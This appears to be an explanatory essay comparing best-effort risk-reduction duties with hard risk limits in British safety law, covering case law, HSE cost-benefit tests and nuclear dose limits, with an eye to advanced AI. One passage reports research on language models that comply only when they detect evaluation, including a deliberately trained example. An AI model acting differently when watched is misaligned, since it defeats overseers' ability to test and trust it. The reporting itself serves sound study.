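# Best-effort risk reduction duties and hard risk limits in safety law

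## Two ways the law decides whether an activity is safe enough

Safety law governs activities that can injure or kill people, such as factory work, mining, nuclear power generation, aviation, gas extraction and the use of medical devices. Few of these activities can be free of risk, so legislators and regulators need a rule for deciding when one is safe enough to carry on. They commonly use two kinds of rule. A best-effort duty requires the operator to take every risk-reducing measure that meets some test of reasonableness or possibility, but sets no level of risk that the operator must reach. A hard limit sets a level of risk or exposure above which the activity must stop or may not start, whatever it would cost to comply. Some regimes use one of these rules and some use both.

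The choice between a best-effort duty and a hard limit often makes little difference for ordinary hazards, but it matters a great deal when an activity is very dangerous and nobody knows an effective way to make it safer. Developers of advanced AI may be in that position, since they cannot yet show that their systems will behave as intended in untested situations.

### Risk, and whose risk it is

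Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes hazards from risks in *ALARP "at a glance"*, its guide for new staff. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase. A risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. The international safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk the same way, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adopts that definition for advanced AI. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures. HSE tells its staff that this risk never falls to zero unless the activity stops.

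Individual risk is the yearly chance that the activity kills a particular person, who is usually imaginary. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the regulator's account of how it makes decisions, describes "hypothetical persons" such as a healthy worker exposed for exactly forty hours a week, or a child who never leaves the house nearest a nuclear plant. Hypothetical persons are useful because an employer could otherwise keep every worker's calculated risk low by replacing staff before their exposure added up.

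Societal risk is the chance of one accident killing many people. HSE considers it separately because it judges that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each.

Two activities can pose the same societal risk but very different individual risks. For example, two plants might each have a 1 in 100 chance per year of an accident that would kill 100 people. If the victims at the first plant would always be the residents of one street, each of them faces a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100. If the victims at the second would be random residents of a city of a million, each resident faces a yearly risk of only 1 in a million. A limit on individual risk could close the first plant and leave the second running.

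### The two tests in symbols

Let *Cᵢ* be the cost of some safety measure *i*, and *Bᵢ* the money value of the harm it would avert. Let *k* be the disproportion factor, the number by which the safety benefit is multiplied before anyone compares it with the cost. Under a best-effort duty the operator must take measure *i* unless

*Cᵢ* > *k* × *Bᵢ*

British inspectors use a very similar test. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* divides costs by benefits and compares the result with the disproportion factor. If the factor *k* is 1, the test is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. British law favours safety more than that. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an operator may refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE has no formula for gross disproportion, but it reports rules of thumb. Its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for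 risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

The benefit *Bᵢ* requires a value for each death averted. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* currently values a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, of which £1,694,000 is for the loss of life and the rest for lost output and other financial costs. When HSE used a value of about £1 million in 2001, it explained that this corresponded to an average person paying £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, so such figures are not the price of any individual's life.

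The resulting sums can be surprisingly small. The HSE checklist gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Removing that risk entirely over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283 at 2003 prices. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend about £93,000.

The hard limit is shorter. Let *R* be the total risk that remains with every measure in place, and *L* the limit. The operator may run the activity only if

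*R* ≤ *L*

Neither cost nor *k* appears in the hard limit. It applies to the total risk of the activity, whereas the best-effort duty applies to measures one at a time. At an existing plant, HSE compares each option with the present situation, and the operator must adopt whichever option or combination leaves the lowest residual risk without grossly disproportionate cost. Total risk has some indirect effect on the British duty, because HSE thinks *k* should rise with the risk, but a larger *k* only makes more measures compulsory. HSE concedes that tests weighing cost against risk set no upper bound on risk.

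### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose a plant has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that would kill the 100 people who live beside it, which is an average of one death a year. The only known safety measure costs £1 billion and cuts the risk by 1%, so it prevents an average of one hundredth of a death a year. If preventing a death is valued at about £2 million, the measure is worth £20,000 a year. Even if the operator must spend up to 10 times the benefit (*k* = 10), its limit is £200,000 a year, or £5 million over 25 years without discounting. The operator may therefore refuse the measure and still meet its duty, even though the yearly chance of the accident remains 1 in 100.

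The exact figures in a calculation like this are not very reliable. HSE warns that the inputs can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and it would not accept a refusal based on a narrower margin than that. Here the cost is 200 times too high, so errors of that size would not change the conclusion.

A stricter factor would not protect the neighbours either. The measure becomes compulsory only when *k* reaches 2,000. Even if the law ignored cost and required the operator to do everything possible, the operator would spend the billion pounds and still run the plant at a risk of 0.99 in 100, because a best-effort duty can require only measures that exist.

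HSE suggests a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public. If the law set this as a limit on the risk to each neighbour, the plant would have to stop, because the risk would be 100 times the limit without the measure and 99 times with it.

HSE does not read the duty as requiring an operator to close a plant. Closure would avert the whole £2 million of expected harm each year, so if it counted as a measure and *k* were 10, the operator would have to close any plant worth less than £20 million a year. HSE says it could not block an undertaking by rejecting a design that the business needs to achieve its essential purpose. The question is then how to reduce the risks of that design. HSE expects such cases to be rare, because most businesses have several ways to reach the same end. It can halt work where an operator has neglected a reasonable measure, but the operator can remedy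 this by taking the measure.

In practice HSE would not accept the imaginary plant, because HSE also sets an upper limit on risk, separate from the duty. Under its checklist, a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk. The formula does not include this limit.

There are real cases like this, but few. British regulations of 1967 banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that turns directly from solid to vapour. HSE lists these among activities so dangerous and so hard to control that no available measure could be relied on. The ban was later kept partly because industry had come to use alternatives, which the neighbours of the imaginary plant do not have.

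The opposite failure, in which a plant meets the hard limit but lacks a worthwhile precaution, is easier to overlook. Suppose a second plant, also with 100 neighbours, has a yearly accident chance of 1 in 100,000, so each neighbour's risk is a tenth of the limit. A £10,000 device would halve that risk. It would avert 0.0005 deaths a year, worth £1,000 a year or £25,000 over 25 years, so the operator must install it even with *k* at 1. With *k* at 10, the operator would have to install it at any price up to £250,000. The hard limit alone would not require the device, because the risk is already below the limit.

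HSE also objects that regulators who enforce limits often have to reason from worst-case scenarios that bear little resemblance to reality, so they overestimate risks and require safety measures at disproportionate cost. It says that its own upper limits "rarely bite", partly because most British industries run well below them. This is some evidence that the best-effort duty, more than the limits, usually determines how far established industries reduce risk, since good measures there are known and affordable. It is weaker evidence about a new technology, for which good measures may be unknown or unaffordable.

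### What to compare in each case

How either kind of rule works in practice depends on who sets the test, whether cost counts, who bears the burden of proof, and what happens if an activity fails the test.

The British Parliament wrote "reasonably practicable" into the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, and the courts ultimately decide whether an operator has done enough. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes its guidance as its view of what the law requires. A hard limit may come from a legislature, a regulator or a company's own policy, which the company can rewrite.

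Cost can matter under both approaches. Under the British duty, the cost of a measure counts, but HSE will not consider whether a particular operator can afford it. A hard limit may also have been set with cost in mind. One example is the maximum exposure limits for dangerous substances that HSE described in 2001. Regulators set each one at a level that was reasonably practicable for the kind of work where control was hardest. Cost therefore helped determine the limit, but no employer could use it as an excuse for exceeding that limit.

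When the evidence is inconclusive, the party with the burden of proof loses. In Britain, the operator must take a safety measure unless it can show that the measure is grossly disproportionate. Under a hard limit, if nobody can establish whether *R* is above or below *L*, the activity must stop if the operator has to prove that *R* is below *L*, but can continue if the regulator has to prove that *R* is above *L*. Where the likelihood of an event is highly uncertain, HSE leans towards caution by assuming that the event will happen and concentrating on its consequences.

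Failure to comply can lead to an order to fit the missing measure, a fine, the loss of a licence or closure. A numerical limit is only a target unless the law requires the activity to stop when the limit is exceeded.

An AI developer does not know for certain how a system will behave. Verified alignment means evidence good enough to show that an AI system will pursue the aims its developers intend, including in situations they could not test. Developers lack such evidence partly because scientists still largely do not understand what goals or values, if any, today's most advanced systems have, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a review of research priorities in AI safety. Researchers therefore mostly study whether a system behaves as intended, but behaviour under test is limited evidence. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro,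 2026) proves that when a model can pick up signs that it is under evaluation, any finite set of behavioural tests may give identical results for an aligned model and for one that complies only during tests. To show that the second kind of model can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to diverge when the prompt only implied one. Some models in use can already tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour to match, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international scientific review. The proof covers only behavioural evidence, and Santos-Grueiro suggests that evidence from inside a model might distinguish the two. The Singapore AI Safety Institute says that assessing loss-of-control risk, the risk that AI systems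 come to operate beyond human control, is for now more a matter of prediction than an empirical science.

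## The British duty to do what is reasonably practicable

British mining law used the words "reasonably practicable" long before the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applied them to workplaces in general. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, an underground passage that miners walk along. An owner who broke this rule could escape liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to avoid the breach. Judges worked out what this defence meant in a series of accident cases, and inspectors still use the test they developed.

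### Edwards v National Coal Board

In *Coltness Iron v Sharp* (1938), an engineer had taken the guard off a machine at a mine to finish and test a repair, and another worker put his hand into the moving parts. The trial judge thought that a couple of trestles or planks would have kept people away. In the House of Lords, Lord Atkin disagreed, because the danger lasted only a few minutes and he thought any other protection would have taken time, trouble and expense out of proportion to it. His colleagues reached the same result for different reasons, so weighing these burdens against the risk was then only one judge's opinion.

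The Court of Appeal adopted it in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Joseph Edwards, a colliery timberman, was walking along an underground road when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The side fell because of a "glassy slant", a hard, slippery surface in the rock (here a fossilised tree) from which the neighbouring material can slide away. The trial judge found that no inspection could have detected it. Timber supports would have held the side up, but the Coal Board had secured only about half of the road's 400 yards. The Board argued that nothing showed this stretch to be dangerous, so a duty to support it would mean supporting every road in every mine, including those that were perfectly safe. The trial judge agreed, but the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision.

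Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". Before an accident happens, the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner escapes liability only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly out of proportion to the risk.

The Board had never made this comparison. According to CASCAIDr's summary of *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), its officials had not considered whether they could support this road, although more than half of the existing roads already had artificial support. Asquith found too little evidence of risk and cost, both for this road and for all the mines together. The Board had taken over the country's coal mines less than a year before the accident. Lord Justice Tucker suggested that it might have defended itself by showing that it had a plan to secure the roads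 in order of priority and had not yet reached this one, but it had offered no such plan. The Board therefore lost because it had not compared the risk with the cost, and the court did not have to decide what that comparison would have shown.

### Marshall v Gotham and the defect nobody could find

Five years later the House of Lords considered a similar accident and found for the employer. According to ICLR's report of *Marshall v Gotham Co. Ld* (1954), the case arose under 1938 regulations that required a mine's roof to be secure "so far as may be reasonably practicable". A large piece of roof had fallen on a gypsum miner and killed him. The company normally looked for visible faults, then tapped the roof with a long-handled hammer and brought down any part that sounded loose. This usually worked very well, but it could not reveal slickenside, a break in the rock that leaves no gap and so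 does not change the sound. Nobody knew of any other way to find it.

The company could have protected its miners from slickenside only by supporting roofs that seemed sound. Timbering all of them would have cost so much that the mine could not have carried on, and the miner's side conceded that this was not reasonably practicable. After the accident, the company adopted a cheaper option near the site, using hydraulic props and leaving areas unmined where it thought the roof was thin. The trial judge held that it should have done this earlier.

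The higher courts disagreed. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Jenkins rejected the argument that an owner must do everything that engineering allows, short of making the mine unworkable. He thought an owner need do only what seems necessary on the best assessment available just before the accident. In the House of Lords, most of the judges weighed costs against benefits instead. Lord Reid noted that slickenside was very rare and that props would have been expensive, though not prohibitively so. Props would have fallen well short of complete protection and might have made miners feel safer than they were. Since the danger was no more likely at this spot than elsewhere, a duty to prop here would have meant propping the whole mine. Lord Keith agreed with the result but did not accept that liability should depend only on the proportion between risk and sacrifice.

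The last of Lord Reid's points matters most for hazards that nobody can locate. Suppose a mine has 1,000 stretches of roof, and one of them hides a defect with a 1 in 10 chance of killing a miner. If a death is valued at £2 million, supporting that stretch is worth £200,000. An owner who can find the defect must fit a £5,000 prop there. An owner who cannot find it would have to prop all 1,000 stretches, at a cost of £5 million. Even multiplying the benefit by a disproportion factor of 10 gives only £2 million, so this owner may leave every stretch unpropped. The duty therefore protects the miners only if somebody can find the defect, although the danger is the same either way.

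*Marshall* does not excuse every employer whose hazard is invisible. The Coal Board lost even though it could not have detected the glassy slant either. The Gotham company also had evidence that its hazard was rare, since slickenside had not occurred for 20 years. An operator with a new kind of plant has no such record, so it has less evidence that a hidden danger is rare. A hazard that nobody can locate also differs from one that nobody suspects. HSE expects operators to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm. Whether they must consider a foreseeable but unlikely event, such as an earthquake, depends on how bad the consequences would be.

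### The 1974 Act

Section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare at work of its employees. Section 3 extends the duty to other people whom the business may put at risk, such as a plant's neighbours. HSE cites a 1993 case about the Science Museum in which the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger, so a prosecutor does not have to show that anyone was actually in danger.

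Breaching these duties is a crime. In *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, Elliott and Appleby credit the Act with much of the fall in workplace deaths, from more than 650 a year when it became law to below 200. They acknowledge that other social and economic trends may have contributed.

Section 40 of the Act requires an employer on trial to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. Putting the burden of proof on the accused is unusual in criminal law, and in 1975 a member of Parliament asked the government to move it to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused because defendants would already have considered which protective measures were practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975). The Coal Board's officials had not considered this, and under section 40 an employer that made the same omission would have nothing to offer in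 its defence.

Inspectors can also act before anyone is hurt. Under section 22, an inspector who believes that an activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury may serve a prohibition notice, which forbids the activity until someone has fixed what creates the risk. HSE's *Types of notice*, its guidance for inspectors, explains that the notice is valid even if the employer has broken no law, provided that the inspector reasonably believes the risk exists. Parliament has removed the requirement that the risk be "imminent" before a prohibition notice could take effect at once. An inspector may delay the ban where a sudden stop would itself be dangerous, for example in the middle of a chemical process. An appeal does not automatically suspend a prohibition notice. The other main kind, an improvement notice, requires a breach of the law, gives the employer at least 21 days,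 and is suspended during an appeal.

This power comes closer to a hard limit than anything else in these parts of the Act. Section 22 does not mention cost or reasonable practicability, so an employer who has taken every reasonable measure can still receive a notice. If nobody knows how to remedy the danger, the ban can last indefinitely.

It differs from a hard limit because it sets no number and leaves the decision to the inspector, who "may" serve a notice but does not have to. Read literally, "a risk of serious personal injury" would cover roofing, mining and much other lawful work. Inspectors use an enforcement model to choose among these cases, weighing the degree of risk and any benchmark standards. HSE says that the lack of commonly expected precautions may help to justify a notice. Inspectors have less basis for deciding when an activity is so new that nobody yet expects any particular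 precautions.

### How inspectors apply the test

HSE says that it probably makes most of its judgements by comparing what an employer does with relevant good practice, so inspectors rarely weigh risk against cost from scratch. Relevant good practice means standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law for that kind of case. HSE settles these standards in discussion with employers, trade unions and others. An employer who adopts them still has the legal duty, but does not need to work out risks and costs separately because those who set the standards have already considered them. Anyone who wants to do something different must show that it is at least as effective, and cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less.

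Common practice is not necessarily good practice, and HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may fall short of the law. Inspectors also cannot enforce the highest standard they have seen. HSE tells its staff that a few employers may adopt measures beyond good practice for reasons of their own, and that other employers need not copy such a measure until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice.

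If a new technology has no relevant good practice, HSE expects the employer to follow existing good practice as far as it applies and then ask what more it could do. Common sense or professional judgement often settles whether the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate. Where the hazards are serious and the answer is unclear, HSE uses cost-benefit analysis as one consideration among several.

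The rules for that analysis mostly favour safety. According to HSE, only costs to the operator count, and the operator must subtract any savings from the measure, such as reduced damage to the plant. Benefits include harm averted to workers, the public and the wider community, and a death from cancer counts twice as much as other deaths. The operator may include production lost while it fits the measure. If oil or gas stays in the ground and can be sold later, the operator may count only the interest lost through the delay and some extra operating costs.

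The disproportion factors have a less solid basis. The nuclear inspectors' figures go back to what HSE told the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. HSE bases its view that the factor should rise with the risk on Lord Justice Tucker's remark in *Edwards* that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. HSE acknowledges that no authoritative case has considered the question.

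HSE is not entirely consistent on societal risk, the risk of accidents that could kill many people at once. Its general principles require judgements of gross disproportion to reflect this risk in all cases. But its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers plants with major accident hazards, describes a policy of not enforcing reductions where the risk is purely societal. Under this policy, operators should make low-cost or reasonable-cost improvements voluntarily, and larger ones may have to wait until old plant needs replacing. The operator of a plant that could kill many people, but poses only a small risk to each of them, may therefore face less pressure to reduce risk than the general principles suggest.

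### The explosion example, reworked

In HSE's example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340. HSE calculates the benefit of preventing it as follows.

| Harm | People | Value for each person (2003) | Expected harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanently incapacitating injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
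| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £9,283 |

The explosion would do about £37 million of harm. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, it has a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening during the plant's 25-year life, so the expected harm is £37 million divided by 4,000, or about £9,300. HSE multiplies this by a disproportion factor of 10, the highest it thinks likely here, to reach about £93,000.

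These values are old. If the death in HSE's example is valued at HSE's current figure of £2,264,000, and the values of injuries rise in the same proportion, the benefit becomes about £15,700 and the most the company might have to spend becomes £157,000. Pipeline operators use similar methods, and their trade association, UKOPA, updated the value for preventing a death in its guide, *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), in January 2026.

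The rate of explosions affects the result much more than the value of a death does. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 a year, the benefit at 2003 values would be £928,000 and the maximum spend about £9.3 million. The operator usually has to estimate that rate for an accident that has never happened at its plant. HSE's margin of three for uncertain inputs covers only a small part of a hundredfold error. Even so, that margin would make it unconvincing to refuse to spend £200,000, a little over twice the £93,000 maximum, unless the company had already used cautious figures.

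Discounting can also change a close result. Suppose a warning system costs nothing to install and £4,500 a year to run. Over 25 years that is £112,500, more than the £93,000 maximum, so the company could refuse it. But HSE requires operators to check whether discounting would change the decision in close cases. It sets a minimum rate of 3.5% for future costs and a maximum of 1.5% for safety benefits. At those rates, the running costs are worth about £74,000 today, and the maximum, which is ten times the benefit, falls to about £77,000. The company must therefore install the system.

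HSE's intuitions do not always match the arithmetic. HSE tells new staff that spending £1 million to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people is obviously proportionate, but does not say how likely the explosion is. With the 2003 value of a death, a 25-year life and a factor of 10, the company would have to spend the £1 million only if the chance of an explosion were above about 1 in 50,000 a year. At the explosion rate in HSE's chemical plant example, it would have to spend only about £500,000 and could refuse to spend £1 million. Most people would probably share HSE's intuition, which suggests that they give more weight to the size of a disaster than the formula does.

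### Disputes over the wording

The European Commission thought the British duty was too weak. A 1989 European directive required employers to ensure the safety and health of workers in every aspect related to work, without the qualification "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Commission took Britain to the European Court of Justice (case C-127/05) over those words and lost on 14 June 2007. According to the summary in *Commission v United Kingdom (Social Policy)*, the court held that the directive imposes a general duty of safety but does not require employers to be liable where they are not at fault. The Commission had not shown that the British duty, with its qualification, fell short of what the directive required.

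In HSE's news release *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), Bill Callaghan, the chair of the Health and Safety Commission, welcomed the ruling and said that Britain had the best occupational safety record in Europe. Scottish lawyers found the ruling harder to interpret, and Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, complained of its "more than usually Delphic obscurity". The ruling depended on what the European Commission had failed to prove, so it gives little support to gross disproportion or any other way of weighing cost.

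In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), knitting workers from Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire sought compensation for hearing loss caused by noise before 1990. The Supreme Court found for the employers by three to two. Lord Mance, in the majority, criticised the test as too strict, calling the requirement of gross disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. In *Factory fit*, O'Leary, who was one of the barristers on the losing side, finds the decision unsatisfactory in important respects. On his reading, employers still have to prove their defence, but the disproportion no longer has to be gross.

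The older cases give Lord Mance some support. Lord Atkin spoke only of disproportion in 1938, and in *Edwards* only Asquith used the word "gross". Tucker wanted the risk weighed against the measures, with cost given less weight as the risk grew. In *Marshall*, Lord Oaksey also left the word out, but Lord Reid expressly agreed with Asquith. HSE has kept to the stricter reading, and its checklist, updated in July 2024, still requires gross disproportion.

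In the explosion example, a factor of 1 would cut the company's maximum spend from about £93,000 to £9,283. Some bias towards safety would remain, because the employer would still have to prove its case and would lose whenever the figures were too uncertain to decide it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Review reported in November 2025, and the government responded in March 2026. The review's Recommendation 8 would replace gross disproportion with proportionality and would also take into account whether a measure prevents a desirable activity. The second change would depart further from current practice, because HSE does not let a project's financial viability affect the assessment of cost.

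There is a reasonable argument for the change. Safety measures can delay or end a project that would have saved lives, for example if a more polluting power station runs in place of a nuclear one. HSE's method leaves out those lives because it includes only costs to the operator. But under the change, an operator could resist a measure by arguing that the activity is valuable and could not continue with the measure in place. This argument would apply most to the most burdensome measures, which a very dangerous activity may need.

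### Whether stopping can be a reasonable measure

HSE cites no court judgment in its published principles to support its view that it cannot reject a design a business needs for its essential purpose. Judges have been more willing to accept that an employer might have to stop the activity.

The fullest discussion is in *Latimer v AEC* (1953). A rainstorm flooded a factory that covered 15 acres and employed 4,000 people, and the water left an oily film on the floor. The company spread all the sawdust it had, about three tons, but could not cover the whole floor. A worker on the night shift slipped in an untreated area and crushed his ankle. The trial judge found that the company had done everything it reasonably could to clean up, but held it negligent for not closing all or part of the factory.

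The Court of Appeal and the House of Lords both disagreed, though they accepted that some dangers could require closure. Lord Tucker said a careful employer might have to take "such a drastic step" if the danger to workers was grave enough, and Lord Justice Singleton gave the example of a fire. The judges treated the question as one of degree, and the risk on this floor seemed small because nobody else had complained or come to harm. Lord Porter also considered how serious it would be to send the night shift home and how important the factory's work was. Lord Asquith, who had set out the test in *Edwards*, pointed out that nobody had brought evidence of how much disruption closing would have caused.

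Lord Justice Denning had gone further in *Christmas v General Cleaning Contractors* (1951). A window cleaner was standing on a sill, as was usual in the trade, when the window closed on his fingers and he fell 27 feet. Denning said that employers who could not afford adequate safeguards should not ask men to do such work. The House of Lords upheld the result on the more modest ground that a simple wedge would have kept the window open.

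Both were negligence claims, in which the injured worker has to show what the employer should have done. In a prosecution under the 1974 Act, the employer would have to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. If stopping work counts as doing more, the employer would have to justify carrying on. But the judges in *Latimer* were considering a night shift and Denning a way of cleaning windows, and neither case required an entire industry to close for good. *Marshall* was similar. The judges weighed leaving thin roof unmined like any other precaution, but both sides accepted that the company did not have to timber the whole mine, which would have ended the business.

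A temporary or partial stop can therefore be a reasonably practicable measure. Permanent closure could be one only if the courts weighed the whole value of the activity against its risk, and people would then get less protection from more profitable activities. Suppose a plant is worth £100 million a year to its owner, each death is valued at £2 million, and the disproportion factor is 10. The owner would have to close the plant only if it killed more than five people a year on average, or more than ten if it were worth twice as much. If the first plant had 100 neighbours, HSE's ceiling of a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year for each of them would allow an average of only 0.01 deaths a year, which is 500 times stricter.

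The duty can still put a particular company out of business. HSE ignores an operator's ability to pay, so a company that cannot afford a proportionate measure has to stop operating, much as Denning said. If no proportionate measure exists, the company may continue unless an inspector uses section 22 or the regulator treats the risk as so high that it is intolerable.

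## Nuclear safety: an intolerable region, dose limits and the duty to go lower

British nuclear regulation sets an upper limit on risk in addition to the duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In principle, a plant above the limit should not run, but most of the limit is policy that the regulator can relax. The duty to reduce risk below the limit is also changing. Britain is raising the level of risk at which nuclear inspectors stop asking for further reductions, and the American regulator has proposed deleting its version of the duty.

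### The three zones

Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, thought that people had too little information to understand how the government regulated nuclear safety. In his report, which HSE dates to 1986, he asked HSE to publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. Many experts believed that ordinary people could not understand such figures or did not want to know them. HSE published the guidelines as *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised them in 1992, after public comment and an inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point.

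HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People who accept a risk are content to take it more or less as it is, while those who tolerate it live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it properly, and want it to fall further if it can. HSE therefore divides risks into three zones. In the intolerable region, the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in exceptional circumstances. In the broadly acceptable region, the risk is so low that the regulator does not press for further reduction. In the tolerable region between them, an activity may continue if the operator has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. HSE extended these zones to every industry in 2001, explaining that the upper boundary rests on fairness, since everyone has a right to some level of protection, while comparisons of cost and benefit matter most below it.

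HSE based the boundaries on risks that people already ran. A yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced more. HSE made this the upper boundary for workers and set the public's at 1 in 10,000, which was about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It set the lower boundary for everyone at 1 in a million, roughly the risk of electrocution at home, which does not make people change how they live.

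Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted a risk limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for any large industrial plant but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because a new station could broadly achieve it. Feasibility also influenced HSE's exposure limits for dangerous substances.

In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate in agriculture, forestry and related work was 1 in 12,984. This was the highest rate HSE listed for any group of industries, but still only about a thirteenth of the limit for workers.

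HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable when the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on a study of the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. A plant can reach this limit while staying well within the limits on individual risk. If a plant has a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an accident that would kill 50 random residents of a city of a million, it is at the limit for large accidents, but each resident's yearly risk is only 1 in 100 million, a hundredth of the broadly acceptable level.

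### From risk to radiation dose

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which was a division of HSE until 2013, applies the zones to nuclear sites. Its inspectors use guidance called the Safety Assessment Principles to judge an operator's safety case, the documents that justify running the plant. The current edition contains nine numerical targets, some for radiation doses and others for the frequency or risk of accidents. Each target has a Basic Safety Level at the top of the tolerable region and a Basic Safety Objective at the bottom.

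To turn a risk of death into a dose, ONR needs an estimate of how harmful radiation is. It uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose, however small, adds some risk of cancer, and that the risk rises in proportion to the dose. The unit of dose is the sievert, and a millisievert (mSv) is a thousandth of it. A government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton explains the calculation in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025). On this model, each sievert adds 5% to a person's chance of eventually dying of cancer. Dividing the broadly acceptable risk by that figure gives ONR's objective for people who live near a nuclear site:

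0.000001 a year ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts a year = 0.02 mSv a year

The calculation also works in reverse, to show the risk that corresponds to other doses.

| Yearly dose | What the figure is | Risk of fatal cancer from one year's dose |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mSv | Legal limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2.7 mSv | Average British exposure from all sources | 1 in 7,400 |
| 1 mSv | Legal limit for the public | 1 in 20,000 |
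| 0.3 mSv | Highest recommended planning level for the public from one source | 1 in 67,000 |
| 0.1 mSv | Proposed new British level for the public | 1 in 200,000 |
| 0.02 mSv | Current British objective for the public | 1 in a million |

The legal limit for workers matches HSE's upper boundary exactly, and the limit for the public is twice as strict as HSE's.

The taskforce considers the 0.02 mSv objective far too low, partly because the average person receives over a hundred times as much, nearly all of it from natural background radiation and medical procedures. In Cornwall, where the ground releases more radon gas, the average is 8.3 mSv. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody can switch off background radiation and patients benefit from their own scans, whereas a plant's neighbours do not choose its emissions. On the same model, average exposure also carries a yearly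 risk of 1 in 7,400, which HSE would not tolerate from an industrial plant. The taskforce's better argument is that the model is uncertain at very low doses. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), the expert body whose recommendations most countries follow, acknowledges that uncertainty and cautions against adding up tiny doses to predict numbers of deaths.

The levels for accidents appear in ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft of the next edition. The upper level for any individual's risk of death from radiation accidents is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the lower level is 1 in a million. For all accidents at a site that would kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually, the upper level is 1 in 100,000 a year and the lower level is 1 in 10 million. This second upper level is 20 times stricter than HSE's general limit for accidents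 that kill 50.

HSE gave several reasons for judging reactors more severely. A country usually has many of them, so their risks add up. A very large release could make land and buildings unusable for a long time. People may also fear death from radiation more than death from other causes. Finally, society has some choice about whether to use nuclear power, but not about hazards such as tidal flooding in London.

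### How firm the upper boundary is

Only two of the Basic Safety Levels are legal limits, the yearly doses of 20 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public. Both come from the Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017. The other levels and the zones are ONR policy. ONR tells its inspectors that the risk framework has "no legal status" and does not by itself give them a basis for recommending particular actions. HSE describes its boundaries as guidelines that inspectors should interpret with common sense. It accepts, for example, that emergency services may have to work briefly in the intolerable region to save lives.

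ONR expects every installation to meet the Basic Safety Levels, but an existing plant that exceeds one may sometimes keep running. Many such plants date from a time of lower standards or have deteriorated with age. The operator must show that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term. Inspectors should also ask for a clear plan to reduce it within a period "as short as is reasonably practicable". Otherwise they should consider closing the plant or restricting its operations.

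This policy applies the best-effort duty above the upper level, where the limit was supposed to replace it. Suppose an old reactor exposes a neighbour to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 2,000, five times the upper level, and the only remedy is a refit that takes eight years. ONR may let the reactor run for those eight years. If no remedy exists, the operator cannot offer a credible plan, and the guidance points towards closure. The upper level therefore adds something to the best-effort duty, which on its own would let the plant run indefinitely. But the framework only requires inspectors to consider closure, not to order it.

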